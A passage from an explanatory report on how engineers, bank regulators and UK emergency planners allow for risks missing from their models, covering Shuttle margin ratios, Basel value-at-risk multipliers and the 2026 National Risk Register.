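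Benjamin and his co-authors then asked what a detailed assessment would have given at the time, without the lessons of the two accidents. In Hamlin's list of accident sequences, they replaced the figures for the two that had turned out to matter, booster failure and debris strikes during launch. They used the much lower figures that analysts gave at the end of the programme, 1 in 940 for one and 1 in 1,500 for the other. This reduced the total risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Before the 25th flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given, and before the 87th it was about three times.

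Nobody had made such an assessment in 1986, so the factor of 5 comes from comparing two reconstructions. Of the estimates actually made at the time, the 1982 judgement was too low by a factor of at least 80 for the first flight, and the 1983 figure by a factor of about 3. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) cites a report by NASA's inspector general that Shuttle managers had thought the risk was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10 on early flights. A multiplier therefore applies only to assessments of a particular quality. Benjamin and his co-authors say that theirs should not be used with a limited assessment known to leave out important dangers.

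The reconstruction may also exaggerate how much was left out, because the end-of-programme figures are for boosters that NASA had redesigned after the first accident. A careful assessor in 1985 might have given the original, less safe boosters a higher probability of failure.

### O-rings and foam

Both Shuttle accidents came from dangers that NASA already knew about. In January 1986, on the 25th flight, hot gas escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of Challenger's boosters, and reached the external fuel tank. The tank ruptured 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's tank during launch and punched a hole in the front edge of a wing. Hot gas entered through the hole on the way back to Earth, and Columbia broke up, killing its seven astronauts.

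Engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the spacecraft. Youngblood and Dezfuli add that both problems had appeared on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and that the official inquiries criticised NASA's response. Benjamin and colleagues blame both overconfidence after a run of successes and poor checking of models. For example, nobody had properly tested the foam damage model across the full range of flight conditions.

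NASA had therefore listed O-ring failure and foam strikes but underrated them, and the Shuttle's factor of 5 measures by how much. That factor includes no allowance for causes that nobody had listed. Benjamin and colleagues argue that few of those remained by the first flight, because the Shuttle borrowed heavily from the Titan rocket and NASA had tested its new features extensively. They may be right, but the flight record is weak evidence for it. An unlisted cause with a 1 in 200 chance of destroying the Shuttle on each flight would have had a 51% chance of causing no losses in 135 flights.

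### Early failures of rockets and reactors

Uncrewed rockets fail often enough for analysts to count the failures directly. The study lists 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had made at least five launches by 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches that were among a system's first five failed (28%). Across all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems, about 7% failed, so the early launches failed about four times as often.

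Part of this difference is due to how the study weights the rockets. The early figure counts each of the fifteen systems equally, but the Soviet family of Soyuz and Molniya rockets makes up 43% of the launches in the overall figure. If both figures count each system equally, the overall rate is 12%, and the early launches were only 2.3 times as risky.

A fall in the failure rate also overstates the share of risk that was missing at the start, because engineers reduce known risks over time. Benjamin and his co-authors estimate that known risk fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2 as each rocket matured. After allowing for this, they put the initial ratio of total risk to known risk at about 10 for Molniya and Soyuz, which Soviet engineers built under extreme time pressure, and at 3 for the American Atlas. For Delta, which reused the earlier Thor rocket with more reliable parts, total and known risk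 were about equal.

They also found that total risk halved after about 40 flights for all three rockets and the Shuttle. They attribute this to engineers removing each hidden cause after discovering it.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full probabilistic risk assessment, predicted that nuclear power would have one melted core in every 20,000 years of operating a reactor. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate.

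Benjamin and his co-authors attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. The 1975 study had left out the poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island, and analysts did not yet model the kind of mistakes the operators made at Chernobyl. Known risks therefore caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. This result depends on how a single accident is classified, and they admit that some people would classify Fukushima as an underrated risk.

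Three accidents are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The predicted rate was probably too low, because it implied about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. But the usual 95% range for the true rate runs from slightly below the prediction to about twelve times it. The prediction was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design that no American power company used.

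### The margin-ratio table

Benjamin and his co-authors turned this evidence into a table of *margin ratios*. A margin ratio is the risk from unlisted and underrated causes divided by the known risk, so it is one less than the ratio of total risk to known risk.

| Margin ratio | Total risk ÷ known risk | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 flights or other uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that its risk has levelled off | Shuttle and the three rockets after 125 flights |
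| About 1 | About 2 | A new system with mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology, untried scale or tight links between parts | Delta's first 75 flights |
| About 2 | About 3 | New technology, untried scale or tight links, with moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, and somewhat hierarchical management | Atlas's first 75 flights |
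| About 2 | About 3 | The same design challenges, with significant time pressure, but safety first and inclusive management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, had NASA already made its post-Columbia improvements |
| About 4 | About 5 | The same design challenges, with significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, and somewhat hierarchical management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights; loosely, reactors and human error |
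| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | New technology or a scale well beyond past experience, with extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, and very hierarchical management | Molniya and Soyuz's first 75 flights |

Suppose the team building the capsule has new technology, a tight deadline and managers who care about the schedule as much as safety. The margin ratio is then 4. The known risk is 1 in 300, so the missing risk is 4 in 300, and the total is 5 in 300, or 1 in 60. If the agency's limit is 1 in 200, the capsule would pass on its known risk alone but fail once the missing risk is added.

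The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) calculates the allowable known risk from the limit on total risk. If total risk must stay below 1 in 100 and is thought to be five times the known risk, the known risk must stay below 1 in 500. An engineer who mistakenly divided by 4, the ratio of unknown to known risk, would allow a known risk of 1 in 400. The total would then be 1 in 80, which is over the limit.

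This margin is a best estimate, like the insurer's loading for events missing from the data. NASA sets its cost and schedule reserves at 70% confidence, but according to the handbook, missing risk is too uncertain to justify a high-confidence figure. A spacecraft whose calculated risk only just meets the limit may therefore easily be riskier than the limit allows.

### How well the evidence supports the ratios

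Nearly all the evidence for the table comes from four systems, which differ in time pressure, priorities, management style and technology. With so few cases, nobody can tell which of these differences matters most. For example, Delta may have done well because its managers put safety first, or because it was an improved Thor.

Benjamin and colleagues also knew how often each system had failed when they described its managers, which makes it easy to see haste and poor priorities in the programmes that did badly. One row describes a hypothetical Shuttle, and a different one in each version of the table. The first version gives a ratio of about 2 for the Shuttle "if safety had been the top priority with management". The later version gives the same figure for a Shuttle with the improvements that followed Columbia.

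The early rockets had no probabilistic risk assessments to compare with their failures, so the paper infers the known risk from charts of how the failure rate fell. Its estimate of the initial rate depends on how the flights are grouped. For Atlas it uses 53%, because the first ten failures came in the first 19 launches. The paper acknowledges that other analysts got significantly higher and lower initial rates from the same records. It is also inconsistent about Delta. The text puts total and known risk about equal, which gives a margin ratio of 0, but the table gives a ratio of about 1.

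Users of the table have the same freedom. In one of NASA's examples, the builders of a new spacecraft face moderate time pressure and use significantly new technology, but put safety first. The handbook sets total risk at twice the known risk, although the nearest row in the table would make it three times. If the known risk is 1 in 50, doubling it gives a total of 1 in 25, while tripling it gives about 1 in 17. The handbook warns that it is illustrating "a method and manner of thinking" rather than defending particular values.

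The assumption that risk halves every 40 flights is no better supported. At that rate, risk should fall by about a third in the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over that period, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Later the risk changed in steps. Redesigned boosters reduced it by about 40% after Challenger. In the late 1990s, a new way of applying foam without Freon, which damages the ozone layer, raised it by about 80%. Reducing a margin when engineers have found and fixed a cause would be safer than reducing it automatically as flights accumulate.

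Benjamin and colleagues justify treating missing risk as a multiple of known risk by arguing that fixes often protect against more than the danger that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same photographs could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. After Three Mile Island, better control-room displays helped operators deal with many kinds of accident. If fixes often have these wider benefits, work on known risks will reduce unknown ones too.

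Both examples run the opposite way to the argument, because a fix for a danger that analysts had missed or underrated also reduced known risks. Still, the argument is plausible for broad measures. If NASA had begun inspecting the Shuttle in orbit because of meteoroids, it might have found the hole in Columbia's wing. The argument fails for narrow fixes, as the paper acknowledges. If the capsule's engineers removed the parachute danger completely, its known risk would fall to 1 in 500, and a ratio of 4 would cut the calculated missing risk from 1 in 75 to 1 in 125, even though a better parachute would do nothing about a faulty hatch. The warehouse firm's allowance fell in the same misleading way when the firm fitted sprinklers.

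Discovering an accident sequence causes the opposite error. Suppose the analysts find a fourth sequence with a probability of 1 in 300. The known risk doubles to 1 in 150, and with a fixed ratio of 4 the estimated total doubles to 1 in 30. But the capsule is no more dangerous than before, because the analysts have only moved some of its risk from the missing part to the known part.

### Starting from the total risk

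Everett and Dezfuli avoid this by first estimating the total risk from how often similar systems have failed for any reason. They then subtract the known risk to find what is missing. People usually judge the danger of driving from a total too, using accident statistics that include every cause rather than trying to list every way a drowsy or distracted driver might crash.

A system survives only if neither a known nor an unknown cause destroys it. If the two kinds of cause are independent, the chance of survival is (1 − known) × (1 − unknown), and this must equal 1 − total. Rearranging gives

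unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

If the known risk is 0.1 and the total is 0.3, the unknown risk is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. It is slightly more than 0.2 because both kinds of cause would occur on some flights, and those flights count only once in the total. When the risks are small, subtracting the known risk from the total gives nearly the same answer.

Suppose the records of similar spacecraft suggest a total risk of 1 in 60 for the capsule. When the analysts find the fourth sequence, the total stays at 1 in 60 and the unknown risk falls from 1 in 75 to about 1 in 100. This makes more sense than doubling the total.

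The estimate of total risk should still depend on what the assessment shows. Everett and Dezfuli therefore introduce a *completeness factor*, the share of the total risk that an assessment has identified. In their example, it averages 0.3 but is quite uncertain. If analysts estimate that a system's total risk is also 0.3, they should expect the assessment to come to about 0.09. A result of 0.1 would give them little reason to change their estimate, but after a result of 0.2 they should raise it. The method uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to weigh the record of similar systems against the new assessment.

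The completeness factor is the margin ratio in another form. A margin ratio of 4 means that the assessment covers a fifth of the risk, which is a completeness factor of 0.2. The reconstructed figures give the Shuttle a factor of 0.29 at its first flight. Both methods therefore rest on the same weak evidence, although Everett and Dezfuli at least give the factor a range. Their illustration treats one assessment as 100 separate samples, which gives it too much weight.

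The choice of similar systems can affect the estimate more than all of these refinements. NASA faced that choice before Artemis II, the first crewed flight of its new Moon rocket. In March 2026 John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, said that new rockets succeed only half the time, according to Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt*. Yet only 5 of the 19 systems (26%) in Benjamin's data failed on their first launch. According to the same article, Honeycutt also suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 50 for the second or third flight of a crewed programme that launches regularly, and placed Artemis II somewhere between that rate and his figure for new rockets.

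Suppose an assessment put the known risk of such a mission at 1 in 125. The formula would then give an unknown risk of 50% if the total risk were set at 1 in 2, but 1.2% if it were set at 1 in 50. No analysis of the rocket's valves or software could change the result as much as this choice of total. Everett and Dezfuli reply that engineers usually agree on a reasonable range, because most machines are developed from earlier ones. Rocket failure rates, for example, have rarely fallen below about 1 in 200, so they would doubt any claim that a new design would do better than 1 in 500. This is a useful check on optimistic calculations, but it can't be applied to a machine with no close predecessors.

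### What NASA and nuclear regulators require

NASA has adopted a margin mainly as guidance. Its limits on crew risk do not specify how to count missing causes, although Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, say that people expect the limits to apply to the actual risk. The agency's independent safety panel pressed for more, warning that calculated risks apply to a mature design and that early flights of the new Moon rocket and its Orion capsule could therefore be significantly more dangerous, according to the American Institute of Physics.

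Youngblood and Dezfuli think that even a mature system may not become as safe as the calculation implies. A fix can create a new danger, as the change of foam did, and some hidden causes may be impossible to remove. This is a reason to doubt the margin ratio of 0 after 125 flights, as is the loss of Columbia on the Shuttle's 113th flight.

NASA published no estimate of total risk for Artemis II, with or without a margin. It had given a figure of 1 in 125 for Orion before an uncrewed test in 2022, according to KRDO, but Honeycutt declined to give one for the crewed mission. He said NASA had made such calculations, "but I'm not sure we understand what they mean". In those calculations, meteoroids and orbital debris were the largest danger to crews, although neither Shuttle accident had involved them. Honeycutt's caution is understandable, but NASA would have informed the public better by publishing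 a range and explaining it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies more on design rules. As part of defence in depth, it requires a plant's safety systems to tolerate failures. NASA has similar rules for crewed spacecraft. Engineers can follow such rules without estimating the probability of an unlisted cause. When the Commission told plants to look for weaknesses that their designs had not addressed, it set no official limit on the calculated risk of core damage, but most plants reported figures well below the level they thought it wanted.

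If an agency requires a margin, a contractor has an obvious interest in choosing a small one. Dezfuli and colleagues would have the contractor show that the known risk is below its allowance. The NASA office that set the allowance would have to show that it leaves enough room for everything the contractor's analysts have missed.

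## Adding bank capital for errors in the bank's own models

NASA treats its margin for accident causes missing from its risk estimates mainly as guidance, but bank regulators have required something similar since the 1990s. They let large banks calculate part of their capital requirement with their own models, then multiply the result because they expect the models to be wrong. Banks also have far more evidence of their models' accuracy than spacecraft designers do, because they can compare forecasts with results every trading day.

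### Value at risk and the multiplier of three

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose money whenever prices move. Its *value at risk* is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, based on past price movements. Suppose the bank's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4.3. The worst 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the value at risk is 2.33 × 4.3, or about 10.

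The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree common standards, set out how banks could use such models in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). A bank had to calculate its value at risk for a ten-day price move and hold capital of at least three times the average of the last sixty days' figures. Ten-day moves are roughly √10 times as large as one-day moves, so this bank's one-day value at risk of 10 becomes about 31.6, and it must hold about 95.

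Some banks objected that their models were precise and needed no multiplier. The Committee replied that losses can build up over a long stretch of bad markets, and that models have weaknesses. Extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve implies, volatility can change abruptly, and no model adequately captures exceptional events. The Committee judged a multiplier of three to be reasonable, but published no calculation deriving that number from these weaknesses.

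### A later justification

Gerhard Stahl, who worked for Germany's banking supervisor, supplied a calculation in 1997. It relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation). As TU Berlin's *Chebyshev's Inequality* explains, at most 1/*k*² of outcomes can lie *k* or more standard deviations from the average. If the distribution is symmetric, at most half of those outcomes are losses. The 1% point is therefore furthest out when

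1/(2*k*²) = 0.01, so *k*² = 50 and *k* = 7.07

Dividing 7.07 by the bell curve's 2.33 gives 3.03. So if a bank has the right standard deviation but wrongly assumes a bell curve, tripling its value at risk almost reaches the true 1% point.

In the worst case, which is an unusual one, a bank would break even on 98% of days, lose 10 on 1% and gain 10 on 1%. The loss of 10 would be 7.07 times the standard deviation of 1.41. Other assumptions give different multipliers. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derived a tighter limit for distributions with a single peak, even if they aren't symmetric.

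| Assumption, besides a finite variance | Furthest possible 1% point, in standard deviations | Multiple of the bell curve's 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 4.3 |
| Symmetric | 7.07 | 3.0 |
| Single peak | 6.59 | 2.8 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 4.71 | 2.0 |

The distribution of trading results usually has a single peak but is not always symmetric, so it is strange to assume symmetry and not a single peak. The number seems to have come before its derivation, as with the toxicologists' factor of 100.

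The derivation also covers only errors in the shape of the distribution. If the true standard deviation is twice the bank's estimate, the multiplier has to be six. If the variance is infinite, the inequality does not apply. *Risk Measurement with a Safety Belt* shows that a symmetric Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 matches Chebyshev's limit exactly, and that distribution already has infinite variance. Even when the inequality applies, it covers only the 1% point, so it gives no assurance about the size of losses on rarer days.

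If a bank leaves a risk out of its model, multiplying the model's estimate by three adds no capital for that risk. The capital added for other risks will cover the loss only if it happens to be large enough and is still available when the loss occurs.

### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee also made the multiplier depend on how well each model performed. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's result with its one-day value at risk. A day when the loss exceeds that value is an *exception*. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

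| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if the model covers 99% of days | The same chance if it covers only 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (green zone) | 3.00 | | |
| 5 (yellow zone) | 3.40 | 10.8% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 23.6% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| 10 or more (red zone) | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% |

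The increases are meant to bring a weak model up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. On a bell curve, the 99% point is about 1.14 times as far from the mean as the 98% point, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.4 (3 × 1.14) to make up the difference.

In the yellow zone, the bank can avoid the increase only by persuading its supervisor that the model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic unless circumstances are extraordinary, such as when a sudden change in markets causes many exceptions for the same reason.

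No threshold separates good models from bad ones cleanly. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The count also treats a loss just above the value at risk like one fifty times as large, though the Committee asked supervisors to take size into account. (Losses much rarer than one day in a hundred raise a harder statistical problem.)

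### The models in 2007 to 2009

In 2007 the Swiss bank UBS had 29 exceptions. The multiplier stops at 4, so they could raise the bank's required capital by at most a third, and only after much of the loss had happened.

UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgage securities that year. Many of these were the safest slices of pools of mortgage debt, with top credit ratings. For some of them, UBS had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses and then treated the whole position as hedged, so these positions added nothing to value at risk. No multiplier could have corrected this, because UBS had listed the positions but counted their risk as zero.

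Regulators first changed the inputs to the capital calculation. In 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to add a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a year of severe market stress, so that a few calm years could no longer shrink the whole requirement. It also added a charge for defaults and credit downgrades. The Committee's survey suggested that the capital required for trading would roughly triple.

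It later replaced value at risk with *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Suppose a bank sells protection that earns it a little on most days but costs it 500 on one day in 200. That loss is too rare to affect the 1% point, so it adds nothing to value at risk. But it occurs on one-fifth of the worst 2.5% of days, so the expected shortfall is about 100.

The new measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses that banks have seen least often, which makes it hard to estimate. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) found that estimates of both measures are extremely uncertain in small samples, and that expected shortfall is the less accurate of the two. The Committee also reduced the basic multiplier to 1.5, partly because banks now calculate expected shortfall for a period of stress. The calculation therefore includes some of the old allowance for error, much as an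 insurer needs a smaller ENID loading if its estimate already includes past surprises.

### Charges for gaps that somebody has found

Banks also use models to estimate how many borrowers will default, and the European Banking Authority requires them to add a *margin of conservatism* to those estimates. Its 2017 guidelines sort the reasons for a margin into three categories. Category A covers faults the bank has identified in its data or methods. Category B covers changes that make the past a poor guide, such as looser lending standards. Category C covers ordinary statistical error.

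Suppose a bank has 10,000 yearly loan records with a 2% default rate. It discovers that some defaults are missing from its files, so it corrects the estimate to 2.2%. The correction is uncertain, so the bank adds 0.1 percentage points under category A. It has recently started accepting riskier borrowers, so it adds 0.2 points under category B. Under category C, it adds the standard error of a 2.2% rate in 10,000 records, which is about 0.15 points. The bank then calculates its capital as if 2.65% of borrowers will default.

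Under this method, each part of the margin has a stated reason, so if the bank recovers its missing files, it can drop the 0.1 and keep the rest. But category A covers only faults that somebody has noticed, and category C shrinks as records accumulate, even if they don't include the next cause of default.

British supervisors developed a similar charge for trading models, called *risks not in value at risk*. A bank lists the risks that its model omits or captures badly, estimates the loss from an extreme move in each, and holds capital for the important ones. For example, a model may treat two similar bonds as identical, although the gap between their prices can widen suddenly. If UBS's supervisors had required such a list, the hedged mortgage positions would have belonged on it, but the bank would have included them only if someone there had doubted the hedge.

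The newer Basel rules require extra capital when a risk factor has too little price history. A *risk factor* is anything whose movement changes the value of a bank's positions, such as an exchange rate. To include one in its main model, a bank needs at least 100 real prices from the past year, or at least 24 if every 90-day period has at least four. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* adds principles for judging whether the data are good enough. For a factor that fails, the bank must calculate the loss in a severe scenario and hold capital to cover it.

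Unlike the chain ladder, this rule requires more capital where the bank knows less. But the bank can count prices only for risk factors it knows exist.

### Limits that ignore the models

Two further rules do not depend on the bank finding its own mistakes. Both limit how far a model can reduce a bank's capital.

Regulators weight each asset by its risk, so a loan of 100 with a weight of 50% counts as 50 of *risk-weighted assets*. Banks with approved models can calculate their own weights, which are usually lower than the standard ones. The *output floor* requires these banks' risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. The *leverage ratio* requires capital of at least 3% of the bank's total exposure, regardless of risk weights.

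Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 and must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. Those come to 500 under the standard weights and 300 under the bank's own models, so using the models alone it would need 30 of capital. The output floor raises this to 36.25, which is 10% of 362.5, or 72.5% of the standard 500. The leverage ratio requires 30. Now suppose the bank makes a serious mistake and its models give only 150. Using the models alone, it would need 15, but the output floor would still require 36.25 and the leverage ratio 30.

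The leverage ratio is based on exposure, like the allowance the warehouse firm could set without knowing what might go wrong. It requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank at the limit has a reason to swap its bonds for risky loans. The output floor avoids that problem but relies on regulators' risk weights, which can also be wrong. Before the crisis, the standard rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of only 20%.

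### Prudence, double counting and gaming

Regulators disagree about how much of this capital is necessary. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, voted against the American version of the final Basel rules in March 2026. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counted more than 20 important ways the American version was weaker than the international standard, and warned of a "race to the bottom" between countries. Jeremy Kress and two co-authors also argue in *Courting Crisis* that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

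Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thinks the add-ons overlap. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (Bowman, 2026), she points out that banks hold capital for trading losses under the Basel rules and again under the annual stress test, which estimates their losses in an imagined crisis. She argues that excessive requirements reduce lending and push business towards less regulated firms.

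Her objection is good where two charges cover the same known loss. It is weaker against a margin for model error, because nobody can show that another charge already covers an undiscovered mistake. Zipay and his colleagues worried about the opposite problem in aircraft, that people may use the same margin several times.

A third view, from Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998) in *The Cost of Conservatism*, is that the multiplier may give banks a reason to underestimate value at risk as much as possible, even though better methods of estimating extreme losses exist. With a multiplier of three, each $1 a bank takes off its estimate cuts its required capital by $3.

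The backtest removes most, but not all, of this reward. Suppose a bank whose true value at risk is 10 reports 8.8, which covers 98% of days on a bell curve. Using the probabilities in the table, its multiplier averages about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank, so it still holds about 4% less capital on average. Supervisors can ban a bad model, which makes cheating less attractive, but Danielsson and Zhou conclude that a bank can easily underreport value at risk on purpose without breaking the rules. One way is to take on a risk like the protection seller's rare loss of 500, which does not affect the 1% point.

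The evidence that banks do this is mixed. Christophe Pérignon and two colleagues reported in 2008 that Canada's six largest banks had losses above their value-at-risk estimates on two of 7,354 trading days. Accurate models would have produced about 74 such days. The banks were overstating their everyday risk, perhaps to avoid attention from supervisors, but this does not show that they had allowed enough for a crisis.

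### The final Basel rules in late 2026

The United States had not finished its rules by early December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

The March 2026 proposal would replace value at risk with expected shortfall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Banks could use their own models only for market risk, as ISDA's *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026) explains, so errors in their credit models would no longer affect the requirement. For market risk, the proposal has no output floor and caps the requirement at the result of the standard calculation. If that result were 100, a model result of 40 would count as 40, but a model result of 130 would count as 100. Barr says the proposal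 would also reduce the charge for risk factors with too few prices.

Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) reports that the proposal's main rule alone would raise the largest banks' core capital requirements by about 1.4%. But together with related changes, including those to the stress test and to the surcharge for the biggest banks, it would reduce them by 4.8%, or $42 billion. A final rule of November 2025 also weakened the leverage ratio, cutting requirements at the biggest groups' banking subsidiaries by $219 billion, according to Barr's *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025). Bowman says this change restores the ratio to its proper role as a backstop.

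In 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published plans to apply most of the final rules from 1 January 2027 and the new rules for market risk models a year later.

The European Union has applied most of these rules since January 2025 and is raising its output floor in steps to 72.5% by 2030. Alves (2026), in *Bruxelas suspende temporariamente regras de capital de mercado*, reports that the EU delayed the market risk rules until 2027, and that in June 2026 the European Commission softened their effect on capital for three years so that European banks would not face higher requirements before their foreign competitors. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reports that the Commission also planned permanent changes to keep pace with the United States. The Commission was still working on them in December.

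Bautzer (2026) reports in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the temporary relief has done little to persuade European banks to use their own market risk models. Banks that use the standard method need no margin for errors in their own models, but they all depend on the same weights set by regulators, so one mistake in those weights would leave many banks short of capital at once.

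## Writing a national risk register that leaves room for unlisted threats

British ministries, councils, hospitals and power companies base many of their emergency plans on one official list of risks. A threat missing from that list, as volcanic ash was in 2010, can be missing from all their plans. The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 95 entries and describes two ways the government prepares for emergencies it can't specify. The government plans for consequences that many risks share, and it includes an entry for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen.

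### Collecting risks and setting some aside

To prepare the classified assessment behind the register, officials ask government departments, the devolved governments, scientists, companies and universities which emergencies could strike the country. Each risk is assessed for likelihood and harm by its owner, usually the department that deals with the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2022 assessment, officials look for a representative range of risks that can serve as a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning, and do not try to capture every risk.

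The Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry into how Britain prepared for and handled the pandemic, has released part of the UK government's internal guidance for the 2019 assessment. To include an accident or natural hazard, officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the next year. For an attack, they needed credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable. (The guidance also gives the threshold as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, so an official who relied on the percentage would have admitted risks a hundred times rarer than intended.)

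Officials put risks that fell short "under review" and could return to them later. They could do this if a risk was too small to challenge central government, too unlikely, or described too specifically to assess, if a more likely risk would have similar effects, or if there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it".

This last reason counts heavily against new threats. Suppose two threats each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening next year, a hundred times the threshold. One has already happened in several countries, so a department can estimate its probability and enter it. The other comes from a new technology and has no history, so it goes under review and gets no plan, even though it is equally dangerous. Review is still better than forgetting the threat, because somebody is supposed to look at it again. But the Cabinet Office's public account of the 2022 assessment doesn't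 explain why risks were excluded or list those under review, so outsiders cannot check what officials have set aside.

Leaving out a risk is easier to defend when a more likely one has similar effects. If a burst reservoir and a storm would flood the same streets, one evacuation plan may work for both. The approach fails when two causes look alike but need different responses, as happened with pandemics.

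### Writing the scenario and scoring it

The owner of each risk writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which describes the worst plausible version of the risk. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Such a scenario gives planners something definite to prepare for, but it deliberately leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

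The owner then estimates the chance of the scenario happening at least once, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The scores are:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Because the periods differ, two risks with the same yearly probability can get different scores. If a flood and a terrorist attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, the flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3.

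Officials rate each risk's impact from 1 to 5 by combining scores for seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services. They plot each risk on a chart of likelihood and impact, with lines showing how uncertain its position is.

The lines showing uncertainty can be long. One new entry in 2026, "digital resilience failure", draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The register plots it at a likelihood of 5–25% with a "significant" impact, the second-highest level. But the estimates range from 1% to more than 25% for likelihood, and from moderate to catastrophic for impact (Muncaster, 2026, *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*).

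The guide describes six other additions: cyberattacks on water systems, cyberattacks on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. Defence Online (2026) also counts seven new risks, but includes a cyberattack on police systems, which the guide does not mention. The government added the water entry after reports of cyberattacks on the water sector, so at least two of the additions followed real events. Like insurers' exclusions for asbestos and cyber losses, these entries came after harmful events had given the first warning.

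### Expert challenge and publication

Panels of experts from government, industry, charities and universities review the scores. They look for inconsistencies and uncertain evidence, and the government says that including a wide range of people helps it avoid groupthink. Each panel now has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). Scientists are therefore more directly involved than they were when the government dropped volcanic ash as a risk. But because the panels review scores for listed risks, they may never discuss a risk that officials have left off the list.

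The government publishes most of the results but withholds some sensitive details. In the 2023 register, it grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score. If a group contained one risk that scored 5 for impact and another that scored 1, the public would see a single impact score of 3.

### Why Covid-19 fell between two scenarios

Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, found in *Module 1* (2024) that before the pandemic, officials had used only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans.

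| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, official figures linked more than 225,000 deaths in the UK to Covid-19. That was about a quarter of the deaths in the government's 2019 risk assessment scenario for pandemic influenza, but more than a thousand times the deaths in its scenario for a new disease other than influenza.

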